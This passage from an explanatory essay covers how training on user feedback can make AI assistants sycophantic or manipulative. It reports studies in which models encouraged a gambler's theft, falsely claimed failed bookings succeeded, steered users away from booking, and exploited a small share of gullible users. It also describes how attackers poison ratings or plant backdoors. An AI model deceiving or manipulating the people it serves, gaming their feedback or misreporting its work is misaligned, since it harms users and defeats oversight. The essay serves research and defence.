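corrected reward = r − λA.

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ equals β ln(M_agree/M_correct), or zero if that would be negative. For the tenant's question it is exactly 0.2, which cancels the agreeable reply's lead and returns its share to 30 percent. The researchers prove that this solution stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all solutions in which agreement doesn't increase. In theory, a developer gives up as little as possible of whatever else the assistant learned from the ratings. Because the penalty applies only to agreement with a false belief, a tenant who has counted correctly still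 gets a reply that agrees with her.

The penalty prevents an increase but leaves the original 30 percent in place. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect A and a single λ for all prompts, because calculating one for each would take too much computation. Detection is difficult because a reply can support a belief just by leaving out the facts against it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn the forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, but they point to Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement when choosing among several replies.

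Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests learning mainly from what people reject, arguing that errors are easier to specify than preferences. The paper offers no experiments, and the idea would help little if the rejections came from users. A user who presses thumbs-down because she dislikes being corrected trains the model to flatter and agree, just as she would by pressing thumbs-up on praise.

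### When thumbs outweigh the main reward

Developers usually combine several reward signals, and one of them can hold another in check. Suppose the candid reply to the tenant scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while the agreeable reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a weight of w and the main reward carries the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

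agreeable: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The agreeable reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percent. The next table applies the earlier formula to the difference, again with a starting share of 30 percent and β = 0.1.

| Weight on thumbs | Agreeable reply's lead | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.16 | 8% |
| 30% | −0.09 | 15% |
| 43% | 0 | 30% |
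| 60% | +0.12 | 59% |

Sycophancy increases long before the agreeable reply scores higher than the candid one. When thumbs-up/down ratings carry 30 percent of the weight, the candid reply still scores higher, but the agreeable one is about seven times as common as it would be without them. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss this increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

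OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a detailed review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update was one of a series meant to improve the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI combined several changes that had each seemed to help when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

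Offline evaluations before release, which use prepared prompts without real users, generally looked good. The small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

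OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

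*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version in the A/B test won because people returned to ChatGPT more often. It adds that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway to increase engagement. OpenAI's review mentions the testers' unease but states that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on whether anyone had identified the problem before the launch. In both, OpenAI put favourable numbers ahead of people's judgement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison considers the biggest mistake.

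OpenAI was more certain about what it had done than about why the model changed.

| Possible cause | What OpenAI established | What it only believed |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | It had added them as a new reward signal | They probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies |
| The main reward | It had combined several changes to the training | Together they weakened this signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check |
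| Memory | It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases | No broader claim: it had no evidence of a general increase |

The mixed-signal example shows that OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but not how much the thumbs signal contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the signal, and neither account reports such a test. The short account also mentions adjustments meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, which could have made the model more agreeable even without the thumbs signal.

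OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations, and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That weighting might reduce the influence of a pleasant first impression, but it would also reward the model for a more distant outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that this kind of training can produce hidden multi-step strategies.

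OpenAI later reported a more direct repair. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On prepared prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the standard model were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The improvement is large, but it may overstate the change a user would notice if OpenAI used the same kind of scoring for training and testing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that October because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

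### How often do 2026 models give in?

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored at or near zero for sycophancy on simple probes, such as whether the model retracts a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers concluded that such probes had become too easy to measure anything. One of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse on personal disputes in which the writer was in the wrong. It accepted the writer's framing in half the cases, though the sample had only ten prompts.

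The best figures from real use come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which drew on a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked these for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position, speak frankly and praise ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12 percent of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

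In the relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Anthropic also points to pushback, since users objected to Claude's answers in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users objected and 9 percent where they didn't. But at those rates, the additional objections would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or the one-sided stories explain most of the difference.

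Anthropic used these patterns to invent relationship problems for training. The model wrote two replies to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles, so no user's approval was involved. Anthropic then tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to this training because it changed many things between the two models. Another Claude model classified the responses, so it may have missed flattery that it would have produced itself.

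Persistent disagreement produces far higher rates. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in. For up to 25 turns, it read the tested model's latest reply and wrote a new objection. The conversations started from 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 requests for advice that relied on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype as generally true.

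| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A small part of Tang and colleagues' figures for false facts reflects ignorance, because the figures include the 2 to 8 percent of cases in which a model never gave the correct answer. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in, and models weakened their position in 44.3 percent of the turns that used one.

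In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Among the cases where a model gave in and the researchers could analyse its reasoning, the correct position still appeared there 50 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, and better knowledge alone wouldn't have prevented those errors.

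Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these rates measure behavior under unusual pressure more than they predict ordinary use. A conversation also ends at the first collapse, so the cumulative rate can only rise with length. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of turns, it would mark about 22 percent of 25-turn conversations as collapses, which is as high as the lowest figures in the table. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 percent of sampled turns.

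Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages about economic and social decisions to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time. The model in their main experiment, which was about average, was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do.

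### Pretraining, instructions and feedback

Conlon and Schwardmann also provide evidence against the first step in the causal chain. They gave some of their 1,500 participants a more sycophantic version of the same assistant. Those participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. If people dislike flattery, it is hard to see why training on their approval would produce it.

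People may like some agreement, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. Training on approval would then push a blunt model towards that level and, if the reward model were accurate, no further. Participants in their study were also deciding on things like investments and donations, where they had less reason to want support than someone describing a quarrel with her partner. So the finding weakens the claim that users always reward more flattery, though they may still often reward some.

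Conlon and Schwardmann also made the assistant more sycophantic by changing only its prompt, which raised the 29-point difference to 59 points. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as an emergency measure to make the model less sycophantic. However, it later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training, and it relied on training for the lasting repair.

Training an assistant to be warm can also make it more likely to agree with users, and a company could train for warmth without collecting any ratings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* is the title of an April 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

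Pretraining must also contribute. People often agree with each other in the text that models learn from, so a model trained to continue that text will sometimes follow a mistaken question with a mistaken answer. Tang and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3, a small open model, by comparing a version that had only been pretrained with two that had also gone through post-training. On false facts, the pretrained-only version initially failed to give the correct answer in 52 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the other two. When it did answer correctly, it later gave in about half the time, while the post-trained versions gave in more than 80 percent of the time. On stereotypes, the pretrained-only version gave in during 8 percent of conversations, compared with 44 and 62 percent for the post-trained versions.

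Tang and colleagues warn against treating this as strong evidence that post-training is the cause. The pretrained version often repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, and a model that doesn't respond to objections can't be talked out of its answer. Post-training also includes more than learning from approval, and learning to follow instructions could itself make a model more responsive to pressure.

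The amplification formula is compatible with all these causes. Pretraining, instructions and a trained personality influence how often a model agrees before anyone rates its answers, which is the 30 percent in the tenant's example. Training on approval then multiplies that tendency, and can do so quickly. This also fits The Decoder's report that the older version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update, had problems with sycophancy too.

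## Can an assistant learn to manipulate the people who rate it?

A sycophantic assistant tells people what they want to hear. An assistant can also earn better ratings by changing what a rater believes, how they feel, or how much of its work they see. Influencing the rater in these ways is *feedback gaming*, a form of reward hacking.

Suppose the tenant asks her assistant to file a claim for her deposit, and the website rejects the form. If the assistant praises her for standing up to her landlord, it is flattering her. If it tells her it has filed the claim, it is gaming her feedback, because her thumbs-up depends on a false belief the assistant gave her. It would also be gaming her feedback if it frightened her about legal costs until she dropped the claim and thanked it for the warning. Flattery and gaming can overlap. An assistant that tells a gambler one more bet can't hurt agrees with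 him but also strengthens a wish he was trying to resist.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *feedback gaming* in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They include extreme sycophancy but exclude *feedback tampering*, meaning deeper and more lasting changes, for example to a user's values. An assistant can game feedback without intending to deceive, just as Cursor's coding agent learned to issue invalid tool calls without any such intention.

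### The incentive argument

The reason to expect feedback gaming is simple:

1. Training makes a model more likely to give replies that earn a high reward.
2. If the reward comes from a person's reaction, a reply can earn it by helping her or by misleading her.
3. In some conversations, a misleading reply gets a better reaction than any honest reply the model can give.
4. In those conversations, training therefore makes misleading replies more likely.

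The third step needs a *gameable* rater, meaning a person whose positive feedback a model can win by harmful means. People can be gameable for ordinary reasons, such as liking validation, rating a reply before its effects appear, or being unable to see everything the assistant did.

The argument also depends on exploration, because a model that learns from its own replies can only be reinforced for replies it produces. Suppose a safety-trained model encourages the gambler once in 100 replies. The chance that at least one reply does so is 80 percent in a sample of 160 replies, but 5 percent in a sample of five.

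Finally, the optimisation has to be strong enough to overcome the pull towards the reference model. In the formula for the optimal RLHF solution, with β (the strength of that pull) set to 0.1, a tactic that starts in 0.1 percent of replies rises to only 0.7 percent if it scores 0.2 points higher than the alternatives, but to 96 percent if it scores a full point higher.

### Four settings with simulated users

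Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected all these conditions to hold, with 28 variants between them.

| Setting | Variants | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | 4 | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
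| Advice on an action | 8 | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 4 | A user's question reveals her opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers had a language model write about 128,000 opening situations. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Another model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In a typical round, the researchers collected 160 conversations, labelled the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the assistant on those labels with KTO. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

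At first the assistant behaved well in almost every conversation, though it handled some conversations about risky actions badly and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from her workplace and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

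In the booking setting, the model learned to make false reports that users can't detect when they give a rating. It sometimes avoided an outright lie by asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

None of this required long-term planning, since each conversation had only one or two scored turns. MONA, which removes rewards that arrive after a step, might therefore have helped mainly in the advice setting, where users who took the risky action had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. With conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much.

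The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights. They regard these results as a lower bound because they had spent less time adjusting the training for these models.

The researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users, to see how it would justify its behaviour. It almost always defended harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when the user's history made that absurd. In some cases, the reasoning also described manipulating or deceiving users for their own benefit. This doesn't establish intent, because the researchers pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply.

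### When only 2 percent of users are gameable

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward an assistant for making it worse. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Those whose notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot responded well to harmful encouragement, while those described as independent preferred sound advice.

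A made-up example shows why a model might learn to treat gameable users differently from others. Suppose encouragement gets a rating of 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while sound advice gets 5 and 7. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement gets a higher average rating than sound advice only when more than 56 percent of users are gameable. If it can, it raises its average rating by encouraging only the gameable users, however few there are. With 2 percent of users gameable, the average rises from 6.96, when everyone gets sound advice, to 7.04, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

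The model in the experiment learned to manipulate users who rated it. Even when only 2 percent of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, it encouraged those users' harmful wishes and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could identify gameable users even when their notes didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the red group faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit warning may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. When the opening messages and notes were identical, the model had to work out each user's type during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully towards 75 percent of gameable users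 and 20 percent of the others.

Training on millions of ratings can put a habit of manipulation into a personal assistant's shared weights, and its notes about one user can then trigger that habit. The notes may be innocuous, so a developer couldn't prevent this just by deleting references to vulnerability. Using paid annotators is safer because a model can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

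### Repairs that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues found that adding examples from public safety datasets to every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data.

The other repair was to filter the conversations. GPT-4o-mini read each one and removed those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, so that a thumbs-up could no longer reinforce that behavior. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

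In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to steer users away from booking, which also avoided admitting the error. This should have been easy to catch, because the filter could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. However, a question about the weather looks harmless if the filter treats it as ordinary advice.

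In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that passed. A reply that is slightly too sympathetic to a gambler may be acceptable by itself, but repeatedly rewarding such replies can lead to one that no judge would accept.

Later evidence suggests that a judge needs specific training to spot manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied shop and airline assistants that had secret instructions to promote a particular option. In their main example, a customer says that money is extremely tight, and the assistant uses this to argue for a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Classifiers trained on such replies identified this kind of pressure with 79 percent accuracy. Language models prompted with a question about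 the reply, without such training, averaged at most 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were absent from their training data.

### Why standard tests showed little change

Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test checked whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested an answer. The other checked whether a model praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. In the toxicity test, the models completed unfinished sentences.

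The scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently than before training. Adding safety data could improve the scores while the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued, which would give a developer false confidence.

The public tests missed the behaviour because they lacked the situations that brought it out. The behaviour wasn't limited to the tasks used in training. A model trained to give bad advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, which it had never trained on. To detect such behaviour, a developer would have to sample conversations with small groups of users and use a judge that can recognise subtle steering as well as open encouragement.

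### Would real people reward manipulation?

All these users were simulated, and parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and a risky action always led to a good experience, at least in the short term. The gameable users also rewarded bad advice far more consistently than real people would.

Williams and colleagues concede most of this. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it will, and that the 2 percent result means only a small minority of users has to behave this way for that to happen. They also argue that an experiment on real users would be expensive and, for topics such as addiction, possibly unethical.

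The reply is reasonable, but it leaves out how rarely real users rate replies. If users rated 0.6 percent of replies, as programmers did in the Google study, and 2 percent of users were gameable, only about 12 replies in 100,000 would carry a rating from a gameable user. That might be too few for a small product's assistant to learn from. An assistant that gave a billion replies a week would still collect 120,000 such ratings, though only some would come from conversations in which manipulation raises the rating.

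*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to test whether a model could become better at persuading people that its answers were correct without being correct more often. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for accurate verdicts. For the story questions, the researchers trained one model with a general reward model, which had learned from people's comparisons of chatbots, and another with a reward model made for the task.

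| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The story models had learned to invent or select evidence more convincingly. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. A probe for detecting deception inside the model did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

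In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had initially looked like proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The software cut each story from several thousand tokens to 482, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and training couldn't teach the model to answer correctly. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated users, so he was unlikely to dismiss the risk.

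Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They supplied the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer Llama model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they found no reward hacking. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still found no reward hacking, which by their definition requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not fully explain why the original model became misleading.

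They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they did not re-run the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model. Wen and colleagues told them that the judge's information was deliberately limited, since real evaluators can't read everything either. That defence would have been stronger if the original paper had mentioned it. The study shows that a trained model can fool careful people, but it is weak evidence that a well-built RLHF process will produce such a model.

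However, the flawed set-up resembles situations that personal assistants face. A traveller can't see the failed booking, just as the reward model couldn't see the story, and when the airline's site is down, no honest reply will get her a ticket. The critics fixed the problem by giving the judge the missing information, but a developer who trains on users' ratings often can't do this. Chandna and colleagues accept the general incentive argument and stress that feedback from users differs from feedback from annotators.

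A separate experiment suggests that people's ratings won't reliably expose manipulation. Jiang and colleagues report that Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective and had people consult them about choices. The odds that a person picked the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training on feedback would produce such advisers, but it does support the assumption that real raters can be gamed.

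### Larger models and a different training method

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the closest follow-up to the original experiments, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users were gameable. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

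Whether larger models were safer depended on the setting. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84). In the other two settings, advice and politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72, respectively).

To find the reason, the researchers changed the advice setting until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed most of the link between model size and harm. The correlations approached those in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a hint, such as a message that seeks approval. A general-purpose personal assistant probably has more in common with the advice setting, since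 it has no professional role to make it cautious and many hints about its user.

Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, a training method in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. With only five replies per prompt, a rare harmful tactic is unlikely to appear alongside a safe one. The KTO method selected extremes from 160 conversations, which made such a tactic easier to learn. The researchers argue that safety training protects a model by making harmful replies too rare to reinforce. Two models with about seven billion weights and no safety training became far more harmful in the therapy setting than chat models of similar size. Training on replies from another source can bypass this protection, because the harmful replies are already in the data.

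Some larger models got high ratings from gameable therapy users with safer replies, and asking the user questions tended to raise the score. This qualifies the incentive argument, because a gameable rater creates an incentive to manipulate only when no safe reply scores as well and is easier to find.

Most of the seven safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test. Models that did well on it before training tended to become less exploitative in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87), but the test predicted little in the therapy setting. The models' behaviour before training was also a poor predictor. Three of the Qwen models initially treated the two groups of users the same, but one of them later became more exploitative than the smaller Qwen models.

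These users were simulated too, and the models were small and mostly dated from 2024 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models, but gave them secret instructions instead of training them on feedback. Of their 15 models, 14 promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. GPT-6.1-sol complied at most 2.1 percent of the time. Most of these models can manipulate customers on request, which might make it easier for training to bring out these tactics, but at least one recent model is much harder to push in that direction.

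### Rewarding persuasion directly

A developer might also reward influence deliberately, such as when an assistant is meant to negotiate or encourage healthy habits. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects honesty, using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability.

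When the juror started at 10 percent, training raised the 4-billion-weight model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The models also distorted evidence and pressured the juror more often. They invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice too, although they had not trained in either setting. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger gains, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't penalize it either.

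Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise claims they had invented, by showing a model one of its claims along with the evidence and asking if the claim was true. As training went on, the invented claims became easier to spot, but the models became worse at spotting them. So some of the false claims were mistakes rather than lies. Training had rewarded the models for confident claims and never penalised them for losing track of the evidence.

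The repairs worked better here than in the earlier experiments, though none was enough on its own. Combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest ones worked best. With all three, the small models reached a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Teaching a model to detect invented claims did not reliably make it more honest.

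The penalty depends on a judge that can compare each claim with a list of evidence. For bookings and payments, an assistant's record of its tool calls could serve as that list and would expose a false confirmation. The record would be much less useful against an assistant that talks someone out of a trip, because its reply may contain no false statements.

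## Can one user's feedback alter the assistant for everyone?

A rater can try to manipulate the assistant through dishonest feedback, which is called *feedback poisoning*. Suppose the tenant's landlord wants tenants to believe that small deposits can't be recovered. He opens an account, gets the assistant to make that claim and presses thumbs-up. If the developer trains on rated conversations, his may help shape the version that every tenant uses.

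Collecting feedback creates a security boundary, a point where a system accepts input from people it has no reason to trust. What a user types normally affects only their own conversation, but if they rate a reply, the conversation can be used to train the weights that everyone shares. The user writes both the prompt and the rating, while the model writes only the reply. The user also chooses which conversations to submit by rating an answer in them.

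People usually argue that one user's feedback is too diluted to alter the assistant for everyone. If a product collects a million ratings a week, a hundred bad ones are 0.01 percent of the total, and the honest majority should outweigh them.

### What ratings alone could implant

*LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate replies but not write the replies. The researchers mainly used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated training examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences.

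The researchers first measured an upper bound on the effect by putting false replies directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false statement in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of answers to open questions. So training on preferences can change what a model presents as fact, as well as its style.

The simulated ordinary user did less well.

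| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% before, 51–65% after | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Almost no effect |
| Code that skips a standard security check | 53% after | 60% after |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, so a developer who checked only general ability would have noticed nothing.

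The last column matters most because people mostly ask assistants open questions. On these questions, the model did not adopt the invented animal or the false news when trained on up to 5,000 examples, even with 40 percent of them poisoned. When the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half, false claims appeared in 16 percent of answers, but no large product would get half its feedback from one attacker. The attack did work for insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

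The training method mattered too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the figures for the invented animal were 11 percent on multiple choice and 5 percent on open questions. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap in a test where 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the planted reply in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

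The experiments used a simulated pipeline in which a script assigned the attacker's ratings and the model trained on them directly, without the additional reward signals or release tests that a company might use. Hillel and colleagues didn't attack a commercial product, and they acknowledge that such products may have safeguards they couldn't examine. The study shows that one user's feedback can alter a model for everyone, which seems worryingly easy in the case of insecure code, but it doesn't show that a landlord could change what ChatGPT tells tenants.

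### Does the number of bad examples matter more than their share?

Diluting bad ratings with ordinary ones works only if the damage depends on their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues varied both the number and the share of poisoned examples in the false-news test, and the attack's success depended mostly on the number. A hundred poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary ones.

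Their explanation is that poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while honest ratings of recipes and emails push in unrelated ones. A rough formula makes the point:

net push towards the false claim ≈ n × g − q × N × h.

Here n is the number of malicious ratings, N is the number of honest ones, and q is the fraction of honest ratings that concern the same subject as the malicious ones. The average push from one malicious rating is g, and the average push from one relevant honest rating is h. If nobody else asks about the subject, q is zero and N makes no difference.

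Suppose g and h are equal and an attacker submits 250 ratings alongside a million honest ones. If one in 100 honest ratings concerns the attacker's subject, 10,000 ratings count against his 250 and the attack fails. If only one in 10,000 does, his ratings outnumber the honest ones on that subject by 250 to 100. Real training doesn't simply add up ratings, but the formula suggests that a large system is well protected on popular subjects and poorly protected on obscure ones, such as the rules of one town's deposit scheme. Honest ratings also count against a false claim only if users recognise that it is false.

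The largest experiments on this question concern a different kind of poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

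If this holds for ratings, a product becomes easier to attack as it grows, because an attacker needs about the same number of bad examples and has more places to put them. But Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned text themselves and used no ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only change preference labels has a less direct and less predictable influence. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

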